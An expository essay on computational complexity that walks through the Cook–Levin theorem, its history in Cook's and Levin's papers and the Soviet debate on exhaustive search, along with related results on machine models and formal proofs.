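Running time is a function of the input's length, so the way the input is written matters. Most choices make little difference. A number takes about 3.3 times as many digits in binary as in decimal, and an algorithm can convert a list of a graph's edges to a table of all pairs of vertices in polynomial time. Unary notation, in which 5 is written as five strokes, is different because a number with d binary digits can need almost 2ᵈ strokes.

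The knapsack problem shows the effect. Given n items, each with a weight and a value, the problem is to decide whether some of them have a total weight of at most W and a total value of at least V. An algorithm can solve it by filling in a table with a row for each item and a column for each capacity from 0 to W. Each entry is the highest total value obtainable from the items up to that row within that column's capacity. It is the larger of the entry directly above, which leaves out the row's item, and the item's value plus the entry in the previous row for the capacity left after packing it.

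The table has about n × W entries. For 100 items and a capacity of one million, that is 100 million, which is easy for a computer. One million has 20 binary digits. A capacity of 2⁶⁰ has only 61, but the table then has more than 10²⁰ entries. The method takes polynomial time if the numbers are written in unary and exponential time if they are written in binary. Karp's proof that knapsack is NP-complete is for numbers written in binary, which is the usual convention.

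Johnson finds both conventions for writing numbers in Gödel's letter to von Neumann. Gödel's question about proofs of n symbols fits the modern definition only if n is written in unary, but his remarks on testing for primes assume binary or decimal.

### A theorem about one kind of machine

Not every result in complexity theory transfers so easily between types of machine. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that any computation a multitape Turing machine can do in t steps can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous bound, which John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant announced in 1975, was t/log t. For t = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million tape squares and the old one about 25 billion.

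Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b squares. The result of each block of steps depends on only a few blocks of tape from earlier in the computation. Tracing these dependencies back from the end gives a tree about t/b levels high, in which each value has about b bits. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores values at every level and needs b × t/b = t memory, so it saves no memory. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz published a method that reuses the same memory at different levels and needs only about b + (t/b) log b. Choosing b = √(t log t) makes the two terms roughly equal and gives the theorem.

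Williams does not know how to extend the proof to general random-access machines. A block of their steps can use registers last changed in many different earlier blocks, and recording these dependencies takes too much memory. Converting the random-access machine to a Turing machine first does not help. The conversion turns t steps into about t², which makes no difference to whether a problem is in P but cancels the whole memory saving, because the square root of t² log(t²) is more than t. The bound also depends on the shape of the tape, and Williams's bound for machines with two-dimensional tapes is (t log t)^(2/3).

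A larger memory saving on one-tape machines would carry over to random-access machines. Henzinger and colleagues report that an OpenAI manuscript of September 2026 gives a way to simulate t steps of a one-tape machine in about t^(2/5) memory. A random-access machine's t steps become t² steps on one tape, so simulating them would take about (t²)^(2/5) = t^(4/5) memory, which is still less than t. If someone could make the exponent arbitrarily small for multitape machines, the result would also hold for random-access machines. Williams notes that it would also prove P different from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

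Lower bounds can weaken in the same way. *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) concerns a problem about programs that use a stack. If a random-access machine could solve that problem in t steps, a Turing machine could solve it in about t² steps. The quadratic bound therefore implies only that t is at least about N, which is the time a machine needs just to read the input.

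The number of tapes also matters for nondeterministic machines. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, note that a deterministic machine can simulate t steps of a one-tape nondeterministic machine in time exponential in √t. Their own result, for machines with several tapes, gives time exponential in t/√(log t). At t = one million, again ignoring constants, the exponent is 1,000 for one tape and about 224,000 for several. The multitape result depends on algorithms for 3SAT that OpenAI and Anthropic posted in October 2026. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, cautions that the Anthropic preprint is unrefereed and that, as far as he knows, no person has checked its proofs. Even if the algorithms are correct, their running time exceeds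 every polynomial, so they would not settle whether P equals NP.

### Randomized and quantum computers

A randomized machine can toss coins, and it solves a problem if it gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as one likes. In the 1970s researchers found fast randomized tests for prime numbers, decades before anyone had a polynomial-time test without randomness. Most complexity theorists now expect that any problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved this in 1997 on the assumption that certain problems need exponentially large circuits. Such assumptions can be wrong. Sipser had earlier derived a similar conclusion for one kind of randomized algorithm by assuming that memory cannot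 be polynomially smaller than time, but Williams's theorem contradicts that assumption for multitape machines.

Quantum computers are a more serious exception. In 1994 Peter Shor gave a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, and nobody knows one for ordinary computers. If none exists, quantum and ordinary computers are not polynomially equivalent. Proving that they are not equivalent would be hard, because it would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. As Ben Daniel notes, an ordinary machine can simulate t steps of a quantum machine in memory proportional to t by going through pairs of computation paths. Everything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time is therefore in PSPACE.

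Ordinary Turing machines and random-access machines under logarithmic cost are provably polynomially equivalent. It is widely believed but unproved that randomized machines are also equivalent to them, and most theorists expect that quantum computers are not. Nobody can prove that all reasonable machines are polynomially equivalent, because "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

NP-completeness proofs remain valid even if quantum computers are more powerful than ordinary machines. Quantum computers can run the same reductions, so a fast quantum algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Factoring is not known to be NP-complete, and Lov Grover's general quantum search method from 1996 only reduces 2ⁿ trials to about 2^(n/2).

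## The Cook–Levin theorem, step by step

NP contains the same problems whichever ordinary machine checks the certificates, so a proof that covers all of NP can use the most convenient one, usually a one-tape Turing machine. In each step, this machine changes at most the square under its head and moves the head at most one square, so a collection of small clauses can describe its whole computation.

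The Cook–Levin theorem is that SAT is NP-complete. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time by finding a true literal in each clause. The harder part is to reduce every problem in NP to SAT. Every such problem has a polynomial-time checker, so the proof takes an arbitrary checker and an instance x, and builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some certificate makes the checker accept x.

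### The table of a run

Suppose the checker accepts or rejects in fewer than p(n) steps, where n is the length of x and p is a polynomial. Its run then fits in a table with p(n) rows and p(n) columns. Each row shows the tape at one moment, and each column corresponds to one tape square. The head starts at the left end and moves at most one square per step, so it cannot go past the last column. Each cell contains the symbol on its square, and the cell where the head is also contains the checker's state. After the checker accepts or rejects, any remaining rows repeat the row in which it did so.

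As an example, take a very simple checker with two states, "search" and "accept". While searching, it moves right if it reads 0 and switches to "accept" if it reads 1. If it reads a blank, it stays there without accepting. The instance is 00, and the certificate is one more digit. With certificate 1, the table is:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, search | 0 | 1 | blank |
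| After 1 step | 0 | 0, search | 1 | blank |
| After 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 1, search | blank |
| After 3 steps | 0 | 0 | 1, accept | blank |

With certificate 0, the head would end on the blank square, still searching.

A cell in this table can contain any of nine symbols: 0, 1 or blank, either alone or combined with one of the two states. For each cell (i, j), in row i and column j, and each symbol s, the formula has a variable that is true when the cell holds s. That makes 16 × 9 = 144 variables. The reduction from 3-colouring defined its variables the same way, with vertices in place of cells and colours in place of symbols.

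### The four groups of clauses

1. Every cell holds exactly one symbol. For each cell, one clause lists the nine possibilities and 36 more rule out every pair.
2. The first row is a correct start. In the example, cell (1, 1) holds "0, search", cell (1, 2) holds 0, cell (1, 3) holds 0 or 1, and cell (1, 4) holds a blank.
3. Every later row follows from the one above it by a legal move.
4. The machine accepts. A single clause lists every way for a cell in the last row to contain the state "accept".

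The certificate enters in the second group. The clause for cell (1, 3) leaves the digit open, so finding a satisfying assignment includes finding a certificate. Writing the clauses does not. It requires only the instance, the time limit and the checker's rules. (Certificates can differ in length, but padding them to a fixed length takes care of that.)

The third group relies on the head moving at most one square, which means that a cell's content depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If none of these three cells contains a state, the symbol stays the same; otherwise, the checker's rules determine the result. For example, suppose cells (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3) hold 0, "0, search" and 1. The head then moves right and leaves a plain 0 in cell (3, 2). The corresponding clause requires that cell (2, 1) does not hold 0, or cell (2, 2) does not hold "0, search",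 or cell (2, 3) does not hold 1, or cell (3, 2) holds 0. The formula has a clause like this for every combination of three symbols at every position, with two cells above instead of three at the edges of the table.

### Why local checks are enough

Each clause in the third group involves at most four cells, but together these clauses guarantee that the entire run is correct. Once a certificate is chosen, the second group fixes the whole first row. If a row shows the tape correctly, the third group forces every cell in the next row to hold what the machine would put there, so by induction all rows are correct. The last clause is then true exactly when the machine accepts the certificate. Every accepted certificate therefore gives one satisfying assignment, and there are no others. In the example, exactly one of the 2¹⁴⁴ assignments satisfies the formula.

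A nondeterministic machine, which may have several legal moves, needs slightly larger checks. If each cell only had to be consistent with the three above it, one cell could follow a move to the left while another followed a move to the right, leaving two heads in the new row. Clauses that check blocks three cells wide and two high prevent this, because the block centred on the head contains every cell that the move affects. *Mechanising Complexity Theory* (Gäher and Kunze, 2021) uses blocks of this shape, called "covering cards", and requires a matching card at every position. The cards must overlap, or neighbouring parts of a row could be inconsistent.

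### How large the formula is

For n = 10 and p(n) = n², the table has 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells. A checker with two tape symbols and four states has 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 possible cell contents, which gives 100,000 variables. The first group contains 46 clauses per cell, or 460,000. Most cells have 10³ possible combinations of symbols above them, so the third group contains about 9.7 million clauses, which brings the total for a ten-digit instance to about ten million.

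This is still a polynomial reduction. The number of symbols depends on the checker, not the instance, so the number of clauses grows in proportion to p(n)², which is n⁴ here. A program can write out the clauses cell by cell, without running the checker.

This method is a poor choice for translating one particular problem if there is an alternative, because it needs far more variables. The hand translation of 3-colouring gave 9 variables for a triangle. Suppose the input to the general method uses nine digits to record which vertices have edges between them and six to record the colours. A table just large enough for the machine to read these digits has 15 × 15 = 225 cells and, with ten possible symbols for each cell, 2,250 variables.

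### From SAT to 3SAT

Some clauses in the formula are long. In the case of 10,000 cells, the acceptance clause has 200 literals if there is one accepting state. To reach 3SAT, one splits long clauses by adding variables. The clause "a or b or c or d or e" becomes three clauses with new variables u and v:

- a or b or u
- not u or c or v
- not v or d or e

If a, b, c, d and e are all false, the first clause forces u to be true, the second then forces v to be true, and the third fails. If at least one of the five is true, suitable values for u and v satisfy all three clauses. For example, if c is true, u can be true and v false. The same method turns a clause of k literals into k − 2 clauses with k − 3 new variables. Repeating a literal brings a clause with fewer than three up to three.

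Splitting increases the number of clauses in the example from roughly ten million to twenty million. The new formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the original does, so 3SAT is NP-hard. It is in NP for the same reason as SAT, so it is NP-complete.

The splitting cannot continue down to two literals per clause, because a new clause needs a linking literal at each end as well as a literal from the original. Cook noted in 1971 that the two-literal version is in P, because a satisfiability test that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960 solves it in polynomial time. The test combines clauses that contain opposite literals, so that "a or u" and "not u or b" give "a or b". Combining two-literal clauses never produces a longer clause. With 60 variables there are only 7,140 pairs of literals, so the process soon runs out of new clauses. With three literals per clause, "a or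 b or u" and "not u or c or d" give a clause of four literals, and clauses can keep growing.

### What Cook's paper contains

*The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) approached the subject through programs that prove theorems. Dozens of procedures had appeared, and Cook thought the field "badly needs a basis for comparing and evaluating" them. Two of the paper's four theorems concern the predicate calculus, the logic of statements about "all" and "some". No algorithm can decide which of its formulas are contradictory, so no computable function of a formula's length limits how long a prover may take. Most provers worked by substituting particular terms for the variables and testing whether the resulting statements contradicted one another. Cook proposed measuring a prover's running time against the number of such statements it needs. Each of the prover's tests is in effect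 an instance of SAT, which connects the two halves of the paper.

Cook's paper never uses the term "NP-complete", and its main theorem is about tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment, rather than SAT. A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when its negation is a tautology, so testing for tautologies is the same task as SAT with yes and no swapped. Cook built a formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when a nondeterministic machine accepts an input, and then negated it. The negated formula is a tautology exactly when the machine does not accept, so this translation always gives the opposite of the right answer.

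Cook's definition of reduction was broad enough to fix this. He called a problem A "P-reducible" to a problem B if a "query machine" can solve A in polynomial time when each answer about B takes one step. The machine writes an instance of B on a special tape and receives a yes or no. It can make as many queries as its time limit allows and use the answers in any way. To solve a problem in NP, Cook's query machine writes the negated formula, makes one query and reverses the answer. Other subroutine reductions depend on repeated queries, such as finding a satisfying assignment from a series of yes-or-no answers.

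The choice of reduction affects which problems count as equally hard. SAT and the tautology problem are equivalent under subroutine reductions, but nobody knows a polynomial-time translation from SAT to the tautology problem. If one existed, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, which most theorists doubt. Translations therefore distinguish problems that have short proofs of yes answers from problems that have short proofs of no answers, while subroutine reductions do not. Cook used subroutine reductions when he listed prime numbers among the problems that reduce to tautologies. Recognizing composite numbers is in NP, and reversing the answer identifies the primes.

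His formula also differs in some details from the table above. It has separate variables for the symbol on each square, the position of the head and the state of the machine. For 100 steps, two tape symbols and four states, it needs 30,400 variables instead of 100,000. The first row contains no certificate, since the machine guesses as it runs. His only example of a clause for legal moves specifies a single next state, although a nondeterministic machine may have several. A handwritten note follows in the typescript, but Tim Rohlfs, who transcribed the paper, could not decipher it.

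Cook's second theorem is that four problems are reducible to one another: tautologies in general, tautologies in a normal form that mirrors SAT, the version of these that mirrors 3SAT, and the subgraph problem, which is whether one given graph occurs inside another. For the subgraph problem, his construction is easier to follow in terms of satisfying clauses:

1. Take k clauses of three literals each and draw a vertex for each of the 3k literals.
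2. Join two vertices if they come from different clauses and are not a variable and its own negation.
3. Look for k vertices that are all joined to one another.

Any such set includes one literal from each clause, and all k literals can be true together, so such a set exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Cook attached extra pieces of graph to tie each of the k vertices to its own clause, but they are unnecessary because literals from the same clause are never joined. Without them, the construction is a reduction to what is now called the clique problem, and Johnson credits Cook with that result.

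Cook could not add primality testing or graph isomorphism to the list. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. He thought reducing tautologies to primality testing would take deep results in number theory. Primality testing is now known to be in P, but nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is either in P or NP-complete.

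Cook conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can recognize tautologies, and wrote that a proof would be a major breakthrough. Sipser calls this the first precise formulation of the P versus NP conjecture. Cook compared the tautology problem with the halting problem, but remarked that the usual diagonal argument apparently could not be adapted to it. He had not even found formulas on which the Davis–Putnam test takes more than polynomial time. Armin Haken found such formulas in 1985 for resolution, a proof system based on the same way of combining clauses.

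Modern accounts often attribute a tidier theorem to Cook. *The Cook-Levin theorem*, a set of lecture slides by Trystram (2021), gives "SAT ∈ P if and only if P = NP" as the original formulation and treats it as equivalent to the NP-completeness of SAT. This statement follows from Cook's results but does not appear in his paper. It is also weaker than NP-completeness. If P ≠ NP, the same equivalence holds for every problem in NP outside P, whether or not other problems reduce to it. It is still fair to credit Cook with the modern theorem, because his construction, before the negation, is a translation to SAT.

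### One problem in place of a class

The theorem showed that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. Later proofs that a problem is NP-hard, beginning with Karp's in 1972, could therefore reduce just SAT or 3SAT to that problem, instead of every problem in NP.

The mere existence of an NP-complete problem would not have helped nearly as much. Gäher and Kunze point out that one can define such a problem for any model of computation almost without effort. An instance consists of a program, a limit on the length of certificates and a limit on time, and the problem is whether the program accepts some certificate within the limits. Every problem in NP reduces to this one, because the reduction only has to write down the checker and the limits. But anyone who started from it to prove 3-colouring hard would have to make a graph imitate the moves of a machine. Starting from 3SAT, they need only imitate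 "or" and "not". The table argument translates machines into clauses once, and later proofs do not have to mention machines at all. (Levin's own list included a problem about filling a grid according to local rules, which is close to the table itself.)

### Machine-checked proofs

Cook described his formula and wrote that it was "straightforward to verify" that it had the required properties, but he did not include the verification. Gäher (2020) observes that most published proofs do not attempt it either. Nobody seriously doubts the theorem, but checking every detail, including the running time of the reduction, takes a lot of work. Researchers do it with proof assistants, programs that check each step of a formal proof.

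In an early proof, written in the proof assistant ACL2, Ruben Gamboa and John Cowles confirmed that the construction gives the right formula. They also counted the steps of their translation, but without a model of computation they could not connect the result to NP. The main obstacle was Turing machines, which are convenient on paper but hard to use in a proof assistant. Yannick Forster and colleagues wrote about 19,000 lines of code for programming Turing machines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and concluded in 2020 that the machines were inherently infeasible for this purpose.

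Gäher and Kunze overcame the difficulty in 2021 by using two models. They wrote their reductions in the λ-calculus, a small programming language that makes it easier to prove things about programs. They then simulated the λ-calculus computations on a Turing machine and applied the table argument to that machine. They avoided translating the computations directly into formulas because a single λ-calculus step can affect distant parts of an expression, so local checks would be insufficient. Balbach's *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2023) uses Turing machines throughout, in the proof assistant Isabelle. His proof first converts the checker into a two-tape machine whose head movements depend only on the length of the input, so the position of each head at each step is known before the formula is written.

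In October 2025, Wang (2025) wrote on a forum for users of Lean, another proof assistant, that he did not think anyone had proved the theorem in Lean. By September 2026 there were two proofs. One is in Complexitylib, a library that also contains proofs of the time hierarchy theorem and of the fact that random-access machines with logarithmic cost and Turing machines define the same class P. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) contains the other, and defines NP through logic, using a theorem that Ronald Fagin published in 1974. Fagin's theorem is that a problem is in NP exactly when a sentence of the form "there are relations such that ..." can express it. For 3-colouring, the sentence is "there are three sets of vertices such that every vertex is in one of them and no edge has both ends in the same set". Turning such a sentence into clauses is much like the hand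 translation of 3-colouring.

Senellart and Gnatenko counted the lines that each proof needs, separating a project's own lines from those in the libraries on which it draws:

| Proof | Proof assistant | Own lines | Lines in other libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | 19,658 | 25,762 |
| Balbach | Isabelle | 43,946 | 16,838 |
| Complexitylib | Lean | 29,693 | 25,796 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | 6,262 | 14,996 |

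They acknowledge that line counts are a weak measure, since the projects differ in scope and in how they represent inputs. Their total includes a proof that the logical definition of NP matches one based on nondeterministic machines. However, they encode these machines as finite structures and rely on classical results to show that their definitions agree with the ordinary ones over strings of symbols. Their approach has no measure of running time, so it cannot express the time hierarchy theorem.

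The developers of both Lean projects used AI systems to help write proofs. A proof assistant checks these proofs as strictly as any others, but it cannot check whether a definition of NP is correct, so people still have to read the definitions. Senellart and Gnatenko left several other projects out of their comparison because the advertised theorems were empty or rested on unproved assumptions.

Formal proofs for individual problems are also becoming more common. Senellart and Gnatenko's library contains 73 completeness theorems for 14 complexity classes, including proofs for all of Karp's problems. *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions* (2025) notes that some formalizations have revealed errors in earlier paper proofs. Another Isabelle project, poly-reductions, has checked reductions among 26 problems in a tree that starts from SAT. As of July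 2026, it lacked a proof of the reduction from an arbitrary polynomial-time checker to SAT, so it did not yet establish that any of the 26 is NP-hard.

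## Levin and the Soviet work on exhaustive search

Cook came to the theorem from automated theorem proving, and Levin from a Soviet debate about exhaustive search, or perebor, that had begun in the early 1950s. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) is the most detailed account of this debate. It is not neutral, because Boris Trakhtenbrot was a logician who took a side in the debate.

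### Yablonski's theorem

The argument started with the design of switching circuits. Each contact in a switching circuit is open or closed depending on one variable, and current flows exactly when a given Boolean function equals 1. The function that equals 1 when x and y agree can be built with four contacts, with x and y in series on one branch and not-x and not-y in series on a parallel branch. Trying all circuits in order of size always finds the smallest one, but the number of circuits grows very quickly. In 1984 researchers knew that the hardest functions of two, three and four variables need 4, 8 and 13 contacts respectively, but they didn't know the number for five variables.

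Claude Shannon and Oleg Lupanov had shown that the hardest functions of n arguments need about 2ⁿ/n contacts, and that almost all functions are nearly as hard. Sergey Yablonski, who led a seminar at Moscow University, asked how to produce such functions. Tossing a coin for each of the 2ⁿ entries in a function's table nearly always produces one. Yablonski conjectured that any method without randomness must use perebor (exhaustive search), and in 1959 he published what he took to be a proof.

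He considered three operations that require no new design work once a function has a circuit: reordering its arguments, fixing some of them at 0 or 1, and adding or removing arguments that do not affect the value. He proved that a set of functions closed under these operations either contains every Boolean function or contains only functions whose circuits, for large n, stay below a fixed fraction of the maximum size. The reason can be seen in the table of a function of ten arguments, which has 1,024 digits, or 256 blocks of four, one for each way of fixing eight arguments. If the pattern 1001 never occurs as a block, each block is one of 15 patterns instead of 16, and about 1,000 digits are enough to describe the whole table. Functions that avoid a pattern are therefore always somewhat simpler than the hardest ones.

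Anyone who keeps producing functions of nearly maximal size has therefore implicitly produced all functions. Yablonski concluded that any algorithm for the task has to go through all functions.

Trakhtenbrot accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. The theorem does not involve algorithms, whereas people object to perebor because it takes too long. He pointed out that a Turing machine can print, at one digit per step, tables of functions that yield all the others under Yablonski's operations. By Yablonski's standard this machine carries out perebor, yet no machine could print the tables faster. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov also disputed the claim, sometimes sharply.

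Yablonski raised the question of eliminating exhaustive search early. In 1992 Sipser asked Trakhtenbrot whether Yablonski had understood the question in its modern sense. Trakhtenbrot, who printed his reply in *From Logic to Theoretical Computer Science*, saw no direct connection between Yablonski's theorem and the modern question. But he said Yablonski had held his conjecture since at least 1954, two years before Gödel's letter to von Neumann, though he knew of no publication before 1959 that would confirm this.

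### Kolmogorov complexity

In the summer of 1963 Kolmogorov visited Novosibirsk, where Trakhtenbrot then worked, and explained a more general measure of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Using a different programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty binary digits, at most 1,023 have a program shorter than ten binary digits.

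Yablonski's theorem about tables and circuits has a counterpart for strings and programs. In any sequence of strings whose complexity approaches their length, every possible string eventually appears as part of one of them. Yablonski had found a case of a general fact about strings without regularities, and Trakhtenbrot concluded that such facts alone imply nothing about perebor (exhaustive search).

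Trying every circuit always finds the smallest one, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, because of the halting problem. Computing it becomes a perebor problem only if the running time is also limited. The task is then to find a program of at most a given length that prints a given string within a given number of steps. This problem and the existing Soviet debate led Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, to work on perebor.

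Yablonski and his circle distrusted this approach because they thought the theory of algorithms was little more than diagonalization and had no place in a subject that needed combinatorial constructions. Their objection had some merit at the time. Trakhtenbrot admits that nearly all his group's early results relied on diagonalization, and that nobody yet had a natural example of a provably hard problem.

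### Dekhtiar's search with an oracle

In 1966 Trakhtenbrot proposed separating the work of searching from the work of checking. Suppose f maps strings to strings, and an oracle answers any question of the form "is f(x) equal to y?" in one step. A machine can find f(x) by querying the oracle about each string y in turn. Trakhtenbrot conjectured that for many functions no machine can do much better, and Mikhail Dekhtiar proved this in his 1969 master's thesis. If f(x) has 30 binary digits, searching all strings of that length can take about a billion queries, but a nondeterministic machine can guess the string in 30 steps and confirm it with one query.

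In modern terms, Dekhtiar had shown that P and NP differ for machines with access to a suitable oracle, six years before Western researchers announced this result. But his oracle only answers questions about f, and an algorithm has no other way to learn about f. An algorithm for SAT can read the formula itself, as the fast method for clauses of two literals does. Dekhtiar's proof therefore gives no lower bound for SAT. Trakhtenbrot thought at the time that this kind of search captured the essence of perebor, and he still partly thought so in 1984.

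### Levin's two pages

Levin spoke about his results in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971 and in Novosibirsk in April 1972. Just before the Novosibirsk talk, Janis Barzdin heard about the results and telephoned Trakhtenbrot, his former teacher, to say that they were "a turning point in the topics of perebor". Levin's paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), reached the journal on 7 June 1972 and is two pages long. Trakhtenbrot found the English translation confusing and reprinted it with corrections.

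In this corrected version, Levin starts with tasks such as minimizing Boolean functions, finding proofs of limited length and testing whether two graphs are isomorphic. Exhaustive search takes exponential time for all of them, and he writes that "mathematicians nurture the conviction that it is impossible to find simpler algorithms". He cites Yablonski for arguments supporting this conviction, but adds that no one has proved it.

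He then defines a search problem. Given x, one has to find "some y of length comparable with the length of x" that passes a test A(x, y), and the test must run in time comparable with the length of x. Two quantities f and g are comparable if f ≤ (g + 2)ᵏ and g ≤ (f + 2)ᵏ for some fixed k, so each is at most polynomial in the other. Deciding whether a suitable y exists is then a problem in NP. Levin gives six examples:

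1. Given a finite set and a collection of 500-element subsets that cover it, find a given number of them that still cover it.
2. Given a table of a Boolean function with some values missing, find a formula of a given size that agrees with the table. The formula must be an "or" of "and"s.
3. Decide whether a formula of propositional logic is provable or refutable.
4. Given two graphs, map the vertices of one onto those of the other so that edges go to edges. If the second graph is a triangle, this is essentially 3-colouring.
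5. Given two graphs, find a copy of one inside the other.
6. Fill in a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers on the border and rules for which numbers may be neighbours.

The third and fifth are close to problems in Cook's paper. Levin's first theorem is that if any search problem needs a certain amount of time, then so do these six, up to polynomial differences. This is because every search problem reduces to each of them, a property he calls universality.

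Each of Levin's reductions consists of three polynomial-time algorithms. The first translates the instance, the second turns each solution of the original problem into a solution of the new one, and the third turns solutions back. In the reduction from 3-colouring to SAT, the first writes out the clauses, the second sets the variables to match a colouring, and the third reads a colouring off from the variables. Levin's reductions are narrower than Cook's subroutine reductions, but they carry over solutions as well as yes-or-no answers.

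### Tiling as a picture of a computation

Levin started with the sixth problem, now called tiling. The grid can hold the table from the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, with a number for each possible content of a cell. In that table a cell depends on three cells above it, but Levin's rules apply only to pairs of neighbours. One solution is to let the numbers also record the head's movement. If a number means that the head is leaving its cell to the right, the horizontal rule requires the number in the next cell to mean that the head is arriving from the left. The vertical rule then puts the head in the cell below that one.

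The top border can hold the instance and the bottom border an accepting state. The certificate goes inside the grid, where the rules can allow either of two numbers directly beneath a given number, and whoever fills in the grid chooses between them. In a grid of 100 by 100, the border leaves 9,604 cells free. With 100 possible numbers for each cell, there are 10 to the power 19,208 ways to fill them.

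Levin does not explain why he allows 100 numbers. Lipton (2011), in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, assumes that Levin had worked out that 100 were enough for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

Levin's reductions to other problems came out of an argument with his roommate, Yuri Alberton. Levin recalls that Alberton doubted that theory was useful and dismissed tiling as a toy problem. Levin replied that reducing tiling to other problems would show that they were hard, and he then did this for several.

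### Universal search

Levin's second theorem, which he had found before the reductions, is that every search problem has an algorithm optimal up to a constant factor and an added polynomial. The algorithm runs all possible programs in parallel, giving a program of L binary digits a 2⁻ᴸ share of the time. Whenever a program prints a candidate, the algorithm tests the candidate and stops if it is a solution.

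The shares of time must not add up to more than 1, and they never do if no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time.

Suppose a 20-bit program finds a solution in t steps. Universal search runs it for one step in every 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so the search needs about a million times t steps, plus the time for testing. If the program alone took a millisecond, universal search would take about 17 minutes.

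Universal search is slower than a given program by a factor that depends on the program's length but not on the instance. So if some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, universal search does too. If P = NP, people already have a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiable formulas but cannot prove that it runs in polynomial time. On a formula with no satisfying assignment, universal search never stops.

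This optimality is of no practical use, because useful programs are long. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, gives the example of a ten-byte (80-bit) program. The factor is then about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and a millisecond becomes 38 trillion years. Trevisan also shows that reducing the factor to a polynomial in the program's length would prove P = NP. For any satisfiable formula, some program contains a satisfying assignment and prints it. This program is very fast and about as long as the formula, so a universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would find the assignment in polynomial time.

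Anatol Slissenko, who ran the complexity seminar in Leningrad, liked the idea when Levin explained it but came to distrust the word "optimal". In *Leningrad/St. Petersburg (1961–1998)*, he calls the notion "more than dubious" because the constant can completely change the meaning of the result. The theorem is still informative, because Blum had shown that some problems have no best program, even approximately. Search problems always have one for instances with a solution, since a quick test can recognize a solution whichever program produced it.

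Trakhtenbrot also concluded that perebor is, in one sense, both optimal and unavoidable. Universal search is itself a perebor, although it tries candidates in an order that depends on how short and fast the programs that print them are, and nobody knows how long it takes. The 1973 paper states the theorem without describing the algorithm. Vladimir Sazonov in Novosibirsk worked out his own algorithm and published it in 1980.

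### Circuit minimization

Levin almost left the universal problems unpublished. He thought they were of narrow interest and that only a reduction to some popular problem, such as circuit minimization or graph isomorphism, would be worth publishing. He tried for a long time to find one and concluded that it would take somebody smarter. Kolmogorov was keen on universality but found the search algorithm too straightforward to publish. They agreed that Kolmogorov would support the submission of the algorithm if Levin included the universal problems. Levin was in trouble with the authorities and feared that they would soon ban him from publishing, so he submitted several papers that spring.

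The complexity of circuit minimization, the favourite problem of the Soviet debate, is still unresolved. In its modern form, the problem is to decide, given the truth table of a Boolean function and a number s, whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function. Such a circuit is a certificate, so the problem is in NP. Trakhtenbrot wrote in 1984 that nobody had proved it NP-complete and that it most likely was not.

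In 2000 Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai explained why a proof would be hard to find. A reduction from SAT has to turn unsatisfiable formulas, which are easy to write down, into tables of functions with no circuit of size s. They showed that a reduction of the usual kind would therefore give a fast way to produce functions that need large circuits. No such method is known, and it would achieve a weaker version of the task that Yablonski thought impossible without perebor. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions if some entries in the table may be left blank, as in Levin's second problem. For complete tables, the question still appears to be open in 2026.

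### Why no comparable field formed

Levin's result impressed the people who heard him, but V'yugin (2019), in *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, recalls that the paper "went almost unnoticed". In March 1973 Soviet researchers held a conference on complexity for Kolmogorov's seventieth birthday, and the audience had still not heard of Cook's or Karp's work.

The missing proofs are an obvious explanation. Levin wrote that his method would readily give similar results for many important problems, but his paper contains no reductions, so readers had no example to follow. However, Soviet authors often omitted proofs, and *The Levin Translation* (2024) describes Russian papers of the period as famous for this. Researchers in the main centres could learn the arguments at weekly seminars, but these were little help to anyone elsewhere. Some results were never published, even as a two-page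 note. Slissenko reports that Grigori Tseitin in Leningrad found that many combinatorial problems are equivalent to satisfiability or its complement. Tseitin was reluctant to write proofs, and left the seminar in 1973.

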